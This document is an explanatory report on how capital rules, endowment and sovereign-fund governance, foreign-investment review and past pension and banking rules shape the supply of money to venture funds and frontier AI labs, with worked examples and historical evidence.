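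Doubling the charge on all private equity would have a larger effect than doubling it on one stake. The example insurer's share of the industry's private equity is about $1.7 billion. If it all carried a 60% charge, equity would become the insurer's largest risk and diversification would offset less of it. The requirement for the new $100 million stake would rise from $14 million to $36 million. The insurer would also need about $275 million more for the funds it already owned, raising its total requirement by around a sixth. It couldn't easily withdraw from those funds, so it would have to find the capital, sell its stakes to another investor or stop making new commitments.

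Whether an extra cost of one to four points would keep insurers out of AI depends on the returns they expect. The cost would hardly matter to an insurer hoping for gains like Anthropic's between February and May 2026, but it would matter more to one choosing between an average venture fund and a private loan with a dependable yield.

### Recent reforms aim at credit

American regulators have changed many capital rules since 2024, but not the 30% and 20% charges on venture funds. Their main concern is debt. Life insurers held $3.99 trillion of bonds at the end of 2025, and 48.4% of those were privately placed, up from 37.4% five years earlier, according to S&P Global (2026). That is about $1.9 trillion of private debt, eleven times their private equity.

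Several of the reforms concern structured credit, in which a vehicle buys a pool of loans and sells claims on it in slices called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses.

| Reform | Status | Effect on a venture fund stake |
|---|---|---|
| Charge on the lowest tranches raised from 30% to 45% | In force since the end of 2024 | None |
| Stricter definition of a bond | In force since January 2025 | None if held directly, but harder to repackage as a bond |
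| New charges for pools of company loans, with a surcharge on some thin, lower-rated tranches | Adopted June 2026 | None |
| A 0.68% charge for certain home loans in Schedule BA | Adopted June 2026 | None |
| No more special treatment for subsidiaries that hold investments | Adopted May 2026 | May raise the charge if the insurer holds the stake that way |
| Higher charges on loans secured by fund stakes | Under consideration in July 2026 | None if held directly, but a cheaper indirect route would cost more |

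The NAIC's *Life and Fraternal Risk-Based Capital Newsletter* (2026) lists the changes adopted for the 2026 filings. Young reviewed the wider programme in August 2026 and found that only the new definition of a bond had so far changed the rules that directly affect insurers' private equity stakes.

The definition matters because some managers put fund stakes into a vehicle that issued notes to insurers. The insurers received cash from the funds but reported the notes as bonds, which carry a low capital charge. Notes backed by equity now count as bonds only if someone else, such as the holders of lower tranches, takes enough of the equity risk.

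Collateral loans offered a similar saving. An insurer that lends against fund stakes has faced a charge of 6.8% of the loan, compared with 30% for owning the stakes. Some insurers were using such loans to get lower charges, according to a regulators' memo in the NAIC's *RBC Proposal Form* (2025). At the end of 2024, $11.9 billion of insurers' collateral loans were backed by stakes in partnerships, joint ventures or similar companies, mostly the insurers' own affiliates.

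The 2025 draft would have charged these loans the full 30%. After industry comments, the April 2026 version set charges that fall from 27% to 3% as the collateral's value rises relative to the loan. A $100 million loan backed by $200 million of fund stakes would carry a 15% charge. A lower charge makes sense there, because the stakes would have to lose half their value before the insurer lost anything. But venture stakes are hard to value, and an insurer could get a lower charge by accepting a generous estimate of their value.

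Two unfinished projects could affect venture funds more directly. The first is a review of how insurers account for partnership stakes. One option would stop them from recognising a fund's gains until the fund has audited accounts. If a lab's value doubled in May, an insurer might have to wait until the following year to count its share of the gain as capital.

The second is a proposal on diversification in the American Academy of Actuaries' *Correlation in Life Risk Based Capital* (2025). The life formula treats stock market losses and loan defaults as unrelated. The actuaries found an average annual correlation of 24% between them, and a higher one in bad periods, and recommended using 50%. Together with a similar change for interest rates, this would raise the share of the equity charge that remains after diversification from 56% to 83%. On the actuaries' figures, the $23.7 million after-tax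 charge on the stake would then add almost $20 million to the capital requirement instead of about $13 million, an increase of nearly half, even though the 30% charge would stay the same. The changes adopted for 2026 do not include the proposal.

### Should charges follow measured risk alone?

In December 2025, a group of state regulators adopted the principle of "equal capital for equal risk", as the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2026) reports. Under this principle, assets that are equally likely to cause an insurer's failure should need the same capital, whatever their legal form. The NAIC text allows exceptions where life and property insurers' businesses differ substantially.

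The collateral loans best illustrate the case for the principle, because the same fund stakes could carry a charge of 6.8% or 30% depending on the paperwork. When charges don't match risks, insurers have a reason to pay lawyers to repackage assets. A charge set for a purpose other than reflecting risk, such as helping a favoured industry, would create the same incentive.

Insurers with large private portfolios worry that regulators will use the principle mainly to raise charges. Consedine, of the annuity seller Athene, argued that the formula is an early warning and was never meant to prevent every failure, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC gets pushback on fast-track effort to add 'rigor'*. On that view, higher charges would keep insurers from putting spare capital to good use. Athene belongs to Apollo, a large manager of private assets, so it has a lot to lose from higher charges. The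 International Center for Law & Economics (2026) offers some independent support for the industry's position, finding that insurers with more private debt were not financially weaker than others. That finding is useful for judging loans, but it doesn't show that venture stakes are safe, because a loan usually pays a fixed return and a start-up's shares can become worthless.

Neither side can apply the principle to venture funds, because nobody has measured their risk well enough. The American Academy of Actuaries used the S&P 500 to represent all of insurers' equity holdings, including private ones. Even the charges on ordinary shares have rested on different standards. *An updated comparison* (2002) explains that the life charge was based on a two-year holding period and a 5% chance of ruin, while the property charge, then 15%, was based on one year and a different measure of loss. A fund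 with a tenth of its money in one lab may well be riskier than a diversified buyout fund, yet a life insurer holds 30% in capital against each.

Better data could therefore justify a higher charge on venture capital, but a special charge on investments in AI labs would be much harder to defend under the same principles. Regulators are supposed to change the formula only when the change could meaningfully affect their view of solvency across the industry or an identifiable group of insurers. If insurers' stake in Series H was close to $1.9 billion, it was about 0.02% of their investments. Under the principles, other uses of the formula also must not distort its purpose, which is to find insurers short of capital.

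## Does anyone supervise endowments and sovereign funds?

No regulator requires university endowments or sovereign funds to hold capital against a venture stake, as insurers must. An American endowment answers to its university's trustees, and a state attorney general can sue if they misuse the money. A sovereign fund answers to the government that owns it. The US government can tax endowments and can block some foreign purchases on national-security grounds, but usually not a small, passive stake in a lab.

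### What the law asks of endowments

Every state except Pennsylvania has based its law on NCCUSL's *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (2006), a model statute by a national conference of state-appointed lawyers. It requires those who manage a charity's investments to act in good faith and with ordinary prudence, check the relevant facts, keep costs reasonable and normally diversify. As under ERISA, they must judge each investment by its role in the whole portfolio.

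Within those duties, a university can buy any type of investment unless another law or a donor's terms forbid it. States once gave fiduciaries lists of permitted investments, but NCCUSL notes that they no longer do.

The only percentage in the statute concerns spending. A university may spend as much of an endowment as is prudent, given the fund's purpose and how long it should last. States can add a rule that presumes a year's spending is imprudent if it exceeds 7% of the fund's average value over at least three years. Under that rule, an endowment that averaged $10 billion could spend $700 million a year before it had to justify the amount. Few universities spend close to 7%. The average rate in the 2025 fiscal year was 4.9%, according to the NACUBO-Commonfund survey, which an association of university business officers and an asset manager conduct each year.

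State attorneys general are the main enforcers, and they can go to court if a university diverts money from its charitable purpose. The statute does not let them approve investments in advance or set a maximum for venture capital. An attorney general who objected to a stake in an AI lab would have to show that the university had been careless or disloyal.

The lack of capital rules makes sense because an endowment doesn't owe anyone a fixed sum. If its stake in a lab becomes worthless, the university has less to spend on students and research, but no promised pension or insurance claim goes unpaid.

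Universities also have more freedom to refuse to invest in a lab than ERISA plans would have under the Labor Department's latest proposal. Under the charitable-funds statute, they must consider an asset's special relationship to their purposes, so a university could consider whether a lab's conduct fits its educational mission. Donors can also restrict how a university invests their gifts. NCCUSL gives the example of a gift that excludes tobacco companies. A donor could likewise exclude AI labs, but the restriction would cover only that gift. Harvard's endowment consists of roughly 15,000 funds, so one donor's terms would barely affect it.

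### Venture capital in endowment portfolios

Endowments held 12.2% of their assets in venture capital in the fiscal year to June 2025, according to the latest NACUBO study, reported in Chief Investment Officer's *In ‘Turbulent Year,’ University Endowments Report Average 10.9% Return*. The 657 institutions in the study had $944.3 billion in total, so their venture holdings came to about $115 billion, nearly four times the combined venture portfolios of the ten largest US pension investors.

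The 12.2% gives more weight to large endowments, which own far more private assets than small ones. Endowments over $5 billion had 62.2% of their money in alternatives, which include venture capital, private equity, hedge funds and property, according to NACUBO-Commonfund's *Summary Asset Allocations for U.S. College and University Endowments and Affiliated Foundations* (2026). Endowments under $50 million had 11.9%. A rule aimed at endowments' venture money could therefore focus on a few dozen rich universities.

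Harvard has the largest university endowment. It had 46% of its $68 billion in private equity, including venture and growth funds, at the end of June 2026, according to Huxiu's *最赚钱大学基金* (2026) ("The Most Profitable University Fund"). It also held $2.21 billion of shares in SpaceX, which owns xAI. No regulator had to approve this holding, which was about 3% of the endowment.

### The 2025 endowment tax

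The federal government has more direct influence over endowments through tax. Congress first taxed the investment income of rich private universities in 2017, at a flat 1.4%. A 2025 law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, replaced this with three rates that depend on the size of the endowment per student. Cetera Investors' *Wealthy Colleges Face Expanded Endowment Tax* sets out the brackets:

| Endowment per student | Old rate | New rate | New tax on a $200 million gain |
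|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 to $750,000 | 1.4% | 1.4% | $2.8 million |
| Over $750,000, up to $2 million | 1.4% | 4% | $8 million |
| Over $2 million | 1.4% | 8% | $16 million |

Faegre Drinker's *College and University Endowment Tax in the OBBBA* explains that the new rates apply to tax years beginning after 31 December 2025. For universities whose tax year starts in July, the rates took effect in July 2026. The law also exempts more small colleges by raising the minimum for owing the tax from 500 to 3,000 tuition-paying students, according to the law firm O'Melveny. State universities don't pay the tax. In 2023, 56 schools paid the old tax, while Cetera Investors expects only 15 to owe the new one in 2026, five of them still at 1.4%.

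Harvard expects a tax bill of about $300 million for its current fiscal year and has frozen the endowment's payout to the university to help cover it, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Stabilizes Finances With Strong Endowment Returns, Philanthropy* (2026). At a rate of 8%, that bill implies about $3.75 billion of taxable income, or 5.5% of the endowment. Harvard's investments returned 27.1% the year before. The two percentages differ partly because a gain is normally taxable only after a sale.

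That feature could make venture funds more attractive. Suppose a university in the top bracket invests $100 million and earns 10% a year for ten years. If it sells and reinvests every year, paying 8% of each year's gain in tax, it ends up with $241 million. If a venture fund holds the same investment until the tenth year and the tax is paid then, the university ends up with $247 million. The delay adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the annual return, a small advantage that the university could largely get from listed shares it rarely sells.

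Barron's' *University Endowments Are Breaking Up With Private Equity. It's Hard to Do* describes how a higher endowment tax could encourage endowments either to sell private equity or to hold it. While the House of Representatives was considering a top rate of 21%, the head of one endowment said that investors would rather take their private equity gains before the increase. *Endowment Tax Changes Secondaries Market Implications in 2025 and Beyond*, from the law firm Ropes & Gray, also suggested that endowments might sell some fund stakes before the new rates began. But the Barron's article notes that higher rates might favour private equity because it defers gains.

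Yale made the best-known sale. Advisor Perspectives' *Yale’s $2.5 Billion Private Equity Sale Tests its Vaunted Endowment Model* (2025) reports that Yale had considered selling for more than a year and still planned to commit money to private funds. The deal was under way before Congress passed the tax, so the final law can't have caused it, though the threat of a tax might have affected its timing. Stephanie Pries, a lawyer who advised Notre Dame's endowment, told Investment Officer that poor returns were more likely to be the main reason for such sales.

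Broader figures can't yet show whether the tax has changed how universities invest. NACUBO's survey found little change in allocations, but the fiscal year it covers ended days before the tax became law. Harvard's 46% allocation to private equity was measured the day before the higher rate began to apply to the university. When a university sells a fund stake, the buyer takes over any remaining capital calls, so labs would lose funding only if universities also committed less to new funds.

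### The Santiago Principles

The international standards for sovereign funds, called the Santiago Principles, are voluntary. Funds from more than 20 countries, including Norway, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, drew up the 24 principles in 2008 with help from the International Monetary Fund. Western governments were worried that state investors buying into their banks and other large companies might have political motives.

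Under the principles, each fund should have a clear legal basis, publish its purpose, keep its managers independent of day-to-day politics, have its accounts audited and invest on economic and financial grounds. A fund that also considers other factors should say so in its investment policy. A fund could therefore refuse to invest in AI labs on safety grounds and still comply, as long as it disclosed the policy.

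The principles don't set capital requirements or limit how much a fund can hold in unlisted shares. They don't require a fund to publish each holding or notify anyone before it buys into a lab, and no outside authority can punish a fund that ignores them. The fund's domestic law also overrides them, so any binding limit has to come from the fund's own government.

### Norway's limit on unlisted shares

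Norway sets strict rules for its sovereign fund, the Government Pension Fund Global. Often called the oil fund, it invests the country's oil and gas revenue abroad and is the largest sovereign fund in the world. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025) explains that the ministry sets the fund's investment rules and parliament endorses the decisions that matter most to its risk and return. Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the fund within those rules.

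The rules keep the fund out of most unlisted companies. Since January 2011 the fund has been able to buy shares in an unlisted company only if the company's board "has expressed an intention to seek a listing", according to Norges Bank. By its 2023 review, *Investment strategy for the Government Pension Fund Global unlisted equities*, the bank had used this exception only once. It bought a stake in Formula One, the motor-racing business, in 2012, shortly before the company postponed its listing. Boards usually decide to list only shortly before they apply, so the exception rarely lets the fund invest early.

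OpenAI's confidential draft registration statement looks like an intention to list, even though the lab gave no date. If it counts as one, Norway could buy OpenAI shares from a willing seller now without changing its rules.

For years, the fund's managers have asked for broader permission to invest in private equity. BusinessLive's *Norway still won’t let its $1-trillion wealth fund invest in private equity* (2018) reports that the government refused that year, although both the managers and a government-appointed expert group supported the idea. Norges Bank asked again in 2023, proposing to invest up to 5% of the fund, or about $80 billion at the time. The finance ministry rejected the proposal in April 2024.

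Supporters argue that investing in private companies would spread the fund's risks and could raise its returns. Norges Bank also points out that other large funds that care about transparency and costs own unlisted shares. Anthropic's rise in value offers only weak support for their case, because one exceptional company is little guide to how the average private equity fund performs after fees. The studies that GAO reviewed reached different conclusions about whether such funds beat listed shares.

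In 2018 Norway's government objected mainly that private equity would make its wealth fund less transparent, cost more and require more active management, according to Fouche's *Norway's wealth fund should not expand to private equity*. The Edge Malaysia reported that in 2024 the finance minister, Trygve Slagsvold Vedum, again cited fees and transparency and said that allowing private equity would need broad political consensus. Norges Bank itself accepted that private holdings would cost more, take longer to sell and probably show losses in their early years.

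The transparency objection is particularly strong for Norway's sovereign fund, which names every company it invests in. If it bought into a lab through a private fund, that fund's general partner might not let it publish details that Norwegians can see for listed companies. The state might also struggle to sell its stake quickly if the lab caused a political scandal.

The limit was still in place in late November 2026, when Teige wrote in *Who Rules Norway's Oil Fund?* (2026) that the fund's chief wanted access to private equity. Vedum had said in 2024 that the government would keep the question under review.

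The limit delays Norway's investment in AI companies but does not prevent it. Before SpaceX listed, the fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, said the fund would probably buy some shares because it follows global share indexes fairly closely, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Nicolai Tangen*. Digi.no's *Tangen* (2026) reports that he warned in August 2026 that a fall in the big AI companies' shares would affect the fund very heavily. The limit reduces the money available to private labs but does little to protect Norway from an AI crash.

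### Singapore's direct buyers

Singapore has given its two funds, GIC and Temasek, much more freedom. The country's elected president must approve appointments to both boards, but the government says it doesn't direct the funds' individual purchases. Both funds can buy unlisted shares directly, as they did in Anthropic's private funding rounds.

Norway would not have copied this approach even if the ministry had accepted the 2023 proposal. Norges Bank planned to invest in private equity funds, and alongside them in companies those funds had chosen, but said it would not buy unlisted companies on its own. If it had put a tenth of the $80 billion into venture capital and a tenth of that into one lab, the lab would have received $800 million, or about 1.2% of what Anthropic raised in Series H.

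Singapore's government could bar GIC from investing in frontier labs, and Norway's parliament could allow its fund to invest in them. Qatar and Abu Dhabi have the same power over their funds. The United States can't change these funds' domestic rules and can only decide what they may buy within its borders.

### What the lab's home country can block

The main American tool is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury. It reviews foreign purchases of American companies for national-security risks. It can negotiate conditions, such as keeping an investor away from technical information, and the president can block a purchase or order the investor to sell.

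Until 2018, the committee could review an investment in a company only if it might give a foreigner control. Congress then extended its reach to some smaller stakes in companies that work with critical technologies or infrastructure, or hold sensitive personal data. A frontier lab probably qualifies, if only because many users tell its chatbot about their health. What matters then is mostly the rights that come with the shares:

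| What a foreign state's fund buys | Can CFIUS review it? | Must the fund notify CFIUS first? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 25% of the votes in a sensitive company | Usually | Usually, if one foreign state owns at least 49% of the fund |
| A smaller stake with a board or observer seat, access to secret technical information, or a say over sensitive technology or data | Yes | Only in some cases, such as when exporting the company's technology to the investor would need a licence |
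| A small stake with none of these rights | No | No |
| A passive interest in a venture fund with an American general partner | Generally no | No |

The 25% threshold is almost irrelevant to the largest labs. At the Series H valuation, a quarter of Anthropic would have cost $241 billion. GIC could lead a round and still own only a few per cent of the company. If its shares came without a board seat, technical access or similar rights, the committee would have no power to review the purchase.

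An investor can't avoid review just by calling itself passive. Under the older test for control, a stake of 10% or less is exempt only if the investor actually intends to stay passive. If the company is sensitive, an observer seat can subject a much smaller stake to the committee's review. But a sovereign fund that mainly wants a financial return loses fairly little by giving up rights like this. The rules then limit its influence over the lab without reducing the money it supplies.

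When the committee does have jurisdiction, it can act after an investment has been made. In 2023 the Biden administration reportedly made Prosperity7, the venture arm of Saudi Arabia's state oil company, sell its shares in Rain AI, an American start-up designing AI chips. Another investor bought the shares, so the start-up kept the money it had already raised.

The United States also treats foreign investors differently depending on where they come from. It exempts investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand that meet certain conditions from review of smaller stakes that don't give them control, so Ontario Teachers' may face fewer checks than GIC. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a faster process for investors from allied countries and said the United States would keep welcoming passive investment from everywhere.

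Other countries that host labs rely more on ownership thresholds. In Britain, a buyer must get approval before its stake in a company doing certain kinds of AI work passes 25%, and ministers can examine smaller stakes that give the buyer material influence. France requires approval when an investor from outside the European Union passes 25% of the votes in an unlisted company in a sensitive field, including AI. A Gulf or Singaporean fund could therefore buy 10% of Mistral without reaching the French threshold, provided the deal didn't give it control.

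## Have rules on investors changed the supply of venture capital before?

A change in pension rules probably moved a lot of money into venture capital once before. In 1979, the US Labor Department told corporate pension plans that they could prudently put a small part of their money into risky companies. In 1983, investors committed about 13 times as much money to American venture funds as they had in 1978. Congress had also cut the tax on capital gains, and economists have never fully separated the effects of the two changes.

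### The drought after 1974

The prudence duty that ERISA introduced in 1974 did not mention venture capital, but the older law of trusts had treated risk as something to avoid. Many pension managers feared that a court would judge an investment in a failed start-up on its own and call it imprudent, however small a part of the plan it was.

Most trustees therefore kept to ordinary shares and bonds. In *A Whale of a Tale*, a history of American venture investing, Higgins (2023) says that venture funding "all but evaporated" in the mid-1970s. Even endowments, which ERISA does not govern, became more cautious.

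Some of the fall in investment would probably have happened under any pension law. Share prices had collapsed in 1973 and 1974, and pension managers responded by buying more bonds and shares of large, established companies, according to *Interpreting the Prudent Man Rule of ERISA*, a 1977 article. *Up and to the Right* (2024) describes how the federal Small Business Administration set up a task force in 1976 because stock market listings and investment in small companies had both fallen after the recession.

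ERISA had not banned venture capital. *Prudence under ERISA* reports that regulators' staff were already saying in 1977 that a manager should consider how each investment affects the risk of the whole portfolio. These informal statements gave limited comfort to managers who were personally liable for a plan's losses.

The National Venture Capital Association, the industry's lobby, pressed the Labor Department for something firmer. The department issued its regulation on 21 June 1979 and called it a clarification. *Every Rotten Idea Since Adam*, a historian's study of the debates behind the regulation, argues that it greatly changed what prudence meant, and that lawyers and financiers knew this at the time.

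### Commitments before and after the ruling

The best-known figures on what happened next come from *What Drives Venture Capital Fundraising?* (Gompers and Lerner, 1998). The table gives the paper's totals in millions of 1994 dollars. The last two columns come from applying the pension share to each total and rounding to the nearest $10 million.

| Year | Commitments to US venture funds | Pension funds' share | Pension money | Other money |
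|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 427 | 15% | 60 | 360 |
| 1979 | 483 | 31% | 150 | 330 |
| 1980 | 1,245 | 30% | 370 | 870 |
| 1983 | 5,453 | 31% | 1,690 | 3,760 |
| 1985 | 4,191 | 33% | 1,380 | 2,810 |
| 1986 | 4,427 | 50% | 2,210 | 2,210 |
| 1994 | 4,766 | 47% | 2,240 | 2,530 |

Pension money in venture capital grew about 26-fold between 1978 and 1983. Lerner and Nanda describe corporate pension plans' early venture allocations as very modest, but the plans were so much bigger than the venture industry that a small fraction of their assets transformed it.

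Money from other investors, though, grew about tenfold over the same five years and accounted for two-thirds of the total increase. The ruling did not apply to them. It may have encouraged them indirectly, since pension money helped venture firms grow and build a track record, but it is unlikely to explain most of the increase in their investment.

The timing also weakens the case that the ruling increased the supply of venture capital. Commitments rose from $85 million in 1977 to $427 million in 1978, before the ruling, and then hardly grew in 1979. The 1978 increase may be overstated, because Gompers and Lerner knew the size of only three of the nine funds that closed in 1977.

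### How Gompers and Lerner estimated the effect

Venture investment can rise because investors are more willing to put money in (supply) or because more start-ups are worth financing (demand). Economists would normally use prices to tell the two apart, but the price of venture capital is the return that investors expect, which nobody can observe. Gompers and Lerner therefore looked at which investors responded.

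They used yearly commitments from 1972 to 1994 and a variable that separated the years up to 1978 from later ones. They also controlled for the capital gains tax rate, economic growth, interest rates, stock market returns and the value of venture-backed companies that had recently gone public.

With these adjustments, total commitments were nearly nine times as high after the ruling, and pension funds' commitments were almost 12 times as high. Individuals' commitments nearly doubled, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. This pattern is what we would expect if the ruling worked by freeing pension funds to invest.

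The estimates rest on very little data from before the ruling. The regressions for each type of investor have only 17 yearly observations, which would match the period from 1978 to 1994. If those are the years, the pension fund regression includes only one year from before the ruling, 1978.

Margaret Blair, an economist who commented on the paper, raised the broader objection that nearly all the venture activity in the data happened after 1979, so any lasting change that began around then could look like an effect of the ruling. She pointed out that mergers, takeovers and corporate refinancing increased sharply in the same period, for reasons economists did not fully understand.

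Gompers and Lerner also ran the test state by state, with 765 observations. Venture investment per resident was about three times as high after the ruling, even with controls for each state's research spending. But the ruling took effect in every state at once, so the states are not separate tests of its effect. Blair makes this criticism of their estimates for federal tax, and it applies equally to the pension ruling.

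In their main models of individual venture firms, they found no significant effect on whether a firm raised a fund or how large the fund was. But new funds were more likely to specialise in very young companies after 1979, which makes sense if the old reading of prudence had discouraged investment in the riskiest funds most.

### The 1978 tax cut

Congress cut the top tax rate on capital gains to 28% in 1978, within a year of the ruling. Gompers and Lerner estimate that a rate ten percentage points lower goes with about 47% more money for venture funds, although the evidence for that figure is fairly weak.

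Pension funds pay no capital gains tax, yet their commitments to venture funds responded to changes in the rate at least as strongly as individuals' did. Gompers and Lerner conclude that the tax affects venture capital mainly by influencing whether people start companies. A manager who leaves a salaried job to start a company expects to be paid largely in shares. A lower tax makes those shares worth more, which encourages more good start-ups, and these attract more money from every kind of investor.

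Thomas Hellmann, another commentator, doubted this because a founder's tax bill is many years away and depends on whether the company succeeds and what future governments do. He said he had never met an entrepreneur with a new idea who was holding back because of the tax. If he is right, the tax cut is a weaker alternative to the pension ruling as an explanation, though there are other possible causes.

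Replying to both critics, Gompers and Lerner said that public efforts to increase demand for venture capital, by encouraging technology and entrepreneurship, were considerably more effective than steps to increase its supply. People nevertheless often cite their paper as evidence for the power of pension rules.

### Did the 1986 regulation matter more?

*ERISA's Plan Asset Rule and the Institutionalization of Venture Capital, 1974-1986*, a study by a business historian, also challenges the usual account. It argues that the decisive change was the 1986 plan-assets regulation, which created the exemption for venture capital operating companies. The study draws on agency memoranda and interviews with Carter administration officials.

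The prudence ruling reassured pension managers, but venture firms also had to be willing to take pension money. Many would have refused it or kept the amount small if accepting it could make a general partner an ERISA fiduciary. The 1986 regulation gave firms a dependable way to accept the money without that happening.

Gompers and Lerner's figures offer some support for this. Pension funds supplied an average of 31% of commitments from 1979 to 1985 and 46% from 1986 to 1994. But they committed an average of about $1.5 billion a year after the regulation, roughly the same as in 1983 to 1985, so their share rose because other investors put in less.

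Pension funds were also the largest source of venture money by 1984, according to research cited in *Venture Capital and Scientists' Selection into Entrepreneurship* (Li, 2025). So the 1986 regulation cannot have started pension investment in venture capital, though it may well have sustained it. Officials had spent several years drafting and debating the text, and venture firms may have taken pension money in the early 1980s because they expected a workable exemption. The two rules removed different obstacles, and the first might have achieved much less without the second.

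### What the extra money produced

Economists have also used the 1979 ruling to study whether venture capital leads to more patents. Industries with more venture capital tend to produce more patents, but that could be because investors go where the good ideas already are. The ruling helps economists separate the two explanations because it increased the money available for reasons unrelated to any one industry's inventions.

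Kortum and Lerner (2000), in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, applied this approach, among others, to 20 industries over three decades. They found that more venture capital led to significantly more patents. From 1983 to 1992, venture investment averaged less than 3% of what companies spent on research and development, but it may have produced 8% of industrial innovations. SSTI, an organisation that follows technology policy, reports their estimate that a venture dollar was about three times as effective at generating patents as a dollar of ordinary corporate research. Patent counts measure innovation imperfectly, since companies sometimes patent trivial ideas and keep important ones secret.

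Li's study examines the ruling's effect on people instead of industries, using records of 458,703 American scientists from the 1960s. It compares scientists in specialties that depend on intangible assets, such as ideas, with those in specialties that use equipment a bank could accept as security. The first group should have gained more from venture capital because banks were less willing to lend to them.

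After the ruling, the first group's rate of starting businesses rose by 6.4% relative to the second. The relative increase was 14.8% among private-sector scientists and 25.5% among those who also held a patent. University scientists hardly responded. Most of the effect came from counties where venture firms operated. A general economic boom would not obviously produce these differences, so Li's results strengthen the case that the ruling itself contributed to the increase.

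Li cites a much larger claim by Gornall and Strebulaev, who estimate from comparisons between countries that 65% of leading US firms would not have existed without the reform. That figure warrants more caution than the scientists' records, because the United States differs from other rich countries in many ways besides its pension law.

After 1994, states adopted a modern prudence rule for trusts at different times, which makes the rule's effect easier to separate from national trends. According to Li, González-Uribe found that local venture funds received more commitments after their state adopted the rule.

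### When the rules became tighter

All these changes made investing easier. The clearest test of a restriction is the Volcker Rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. The rule aimed to stop banks from speculating with their own capital, and it limited their stakes in private funds, including venture funds. Regulators issued the detailed rules in late 2013 (Biddle and Bornfreund, *Volcker Relief*, 2020).

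*Venture Capital and Startup Agglomeration* (Ewens and Chen, 2025) compared venture firms that were more and less exposed to the change. For each standard deviation of extra exposure, a firm's funds shrank by 20% and its chance of raising another fund fell by 10%. Start-ups received less money at lower valuations, and some moved out of the affected states. Other investors evidently did not replace all of the lost money.

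The damage was concentrated in parts of the country that already had little venture capital. In an interview for NVCA's *VC Policy Pulse*, Mark Kvamme, a founder of the Ohio venture firm Drive Capital, said this was because many Midwestern funds relied on local banks. His own firm could raise money from large endowments and charitable trusts because he knew them from his years at Sequoia, a leading Californian firm. Kvamme was campaigning to change the rule, but his account fits Ewens and Chen's findings.

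Regulators reversed course in 2020 and exempted qualifying venture funds. A bank can now invest in one if the fund does not engage in the short-term trading that the Volcker Rule prohibits and the bank does not guarantee the fund's performance, according to National Law Review's *Volcker Rule Amended to Permit Venture Fund*. Banks with no more than $10 billion in assets and little trading were already generally exempt, according to OCC's *Bulletin 2020-71* (2020), a notice from a federal bank regulator, so the change mattered most to larger banks. Its effect on venture fundraising is hard to measure because the whole market boomed in 2021.

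The effect of regulation on European insurers is harder to isolate. Solvency II's risk-based capital charges took effect across the EU on 1 January 2016, after years of notice, so researchers have no similar group of exempt EU insurers for comparison. Interest rates were also very low, which pushed insurers to look for higher returns. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, reviewed large insurers' portfolios from 2011 to 2016 in its *Investment Behaviour Report* (2017) and found a shift towards less liquid assets, including unlisted shares. The new charges didn't drive insurers out of private equity, though insurers might have bought more without them.

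A rule can also reduce the supply of venture capital by making venture firms less willing to take an investor's money. In 2002, American courts forced public investors to disclose the returns on each of their venture funds. According to Stanford's business school, some venture firms stopped accepting public investors because they feared that details of the companies they owned would become public next. A law that made pension plans publish their stakes in AI labs could have the same result, even if it banned no investments.

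### How accounting rules encourage risk

American public pension plans have another reason to buy risky assets. They can value their future pension payments using the return they expect to earn on their investments, so a higher expected return makes their debts look smaller.

Suppose a plan must pay $100 million in 15 years. If it assumes a return of 6% a year, it reports a debt of $41.7 million today. If it assumes 7%, it reports $36.2 million. The plan owes pensioners the same amount either way, but its reported debt is 13% lower. It then needs investments that could plausibly earn 7%, which safe bonds usually can't.

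In *Pension Fund Asset Allocation and Liability Discount Rates*, Andonov, Bauer and Cremers (2017) tested whether plans respond to this incentive. They compared American public plans with private American plans and with public and private plans in Canada and Europe, where the rules tie the calculation more closely to market interest rates. Pension plans normally invest more cautiously as more of their members retire, but American public plans took more risk. Among American public plans, those with larger funding gaps also took more risk. The extra risk was associated with worse investment performance.

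This study covers risky assets in general, so it doesn't show how much money went to venture funds because of the accounting rules. It does suggest that an accounting change that doesn't mention AI could make public plans less willing to invest in funds that own AI labs. Such a change would also affect shares, property and hedge funds, and would force many states to report larger pension debts.

### Does refusing to invest raise a company's costs?

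Rules like these determine who can invest, but they affect a lab only if they make its funding scarcer or more expensive. Researchers have studied almost the same question about divestment, in which investors sell or refuse to buy a company's shares for ethical reasons.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, find that when some investors refuse to hold a company's shares, its cost of capital usually changes very little. The effect depends on how much of the world's wealth those investors own, how large the targeted companies are relative to the market, and how closely their shares move with other shares. For American ethical investing, they estimate a change too small to affect companies' real decisions. To raise the cost of capital by more than one percentage point, the investors who refused would need to control over 80% of all investable wealth.

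The standard portfolio model shows why:

rise in required return = P × V × (1 − r²) × s × w ÷ (1 − w)

Here P is the extra return investors normally expect from shares over safe assets, V is the variance of the targeted shares divided by that of the market, r is the targeted shares' correlation with other shares, s is the fraction of the market's value they make up, and w is the fraction of wealth whose owners refuse to hold them.

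Suppose AI labs make up 3% of the market and their shares are twice as volatile as the market, so V is 4. Let P be 5% and r be 0.6. If the owners of a fifth of all wealth refuse to invest, the labs' required return rises by:

5% × 4 × 0.64 × 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.1 percentage points

If the owners of half of all wealth refuse to hold the labs' shares, the return the labs must offer still rises by only about 0.4 points, because a small discount is enough to persuade the remaining investors to hold the extra shares. A capital charge has a limited effect for the same reason. Doubling the charge might make a life insurer demand another 1.5 points a year from a venture stake, but the lab has to offer that much only if it can't find a buyer who will accept less.

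Some research suggests that markets adjust less smoothly. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) estimates that each dollar investors move into the stock market raises its total value by about five dollars, far more than standard models predict. If investors are that slow to take the other side of a trade, a large group that refuses to buy could lower prices considerably. *The Price of Sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) found that pension plans held fewer tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares than other institutions, and that these shares earned higher returns than comparable ones. Investors may have demanded those higher returns because so many institutions stayed away, although fear of lawsuits could also explain part of the difference.

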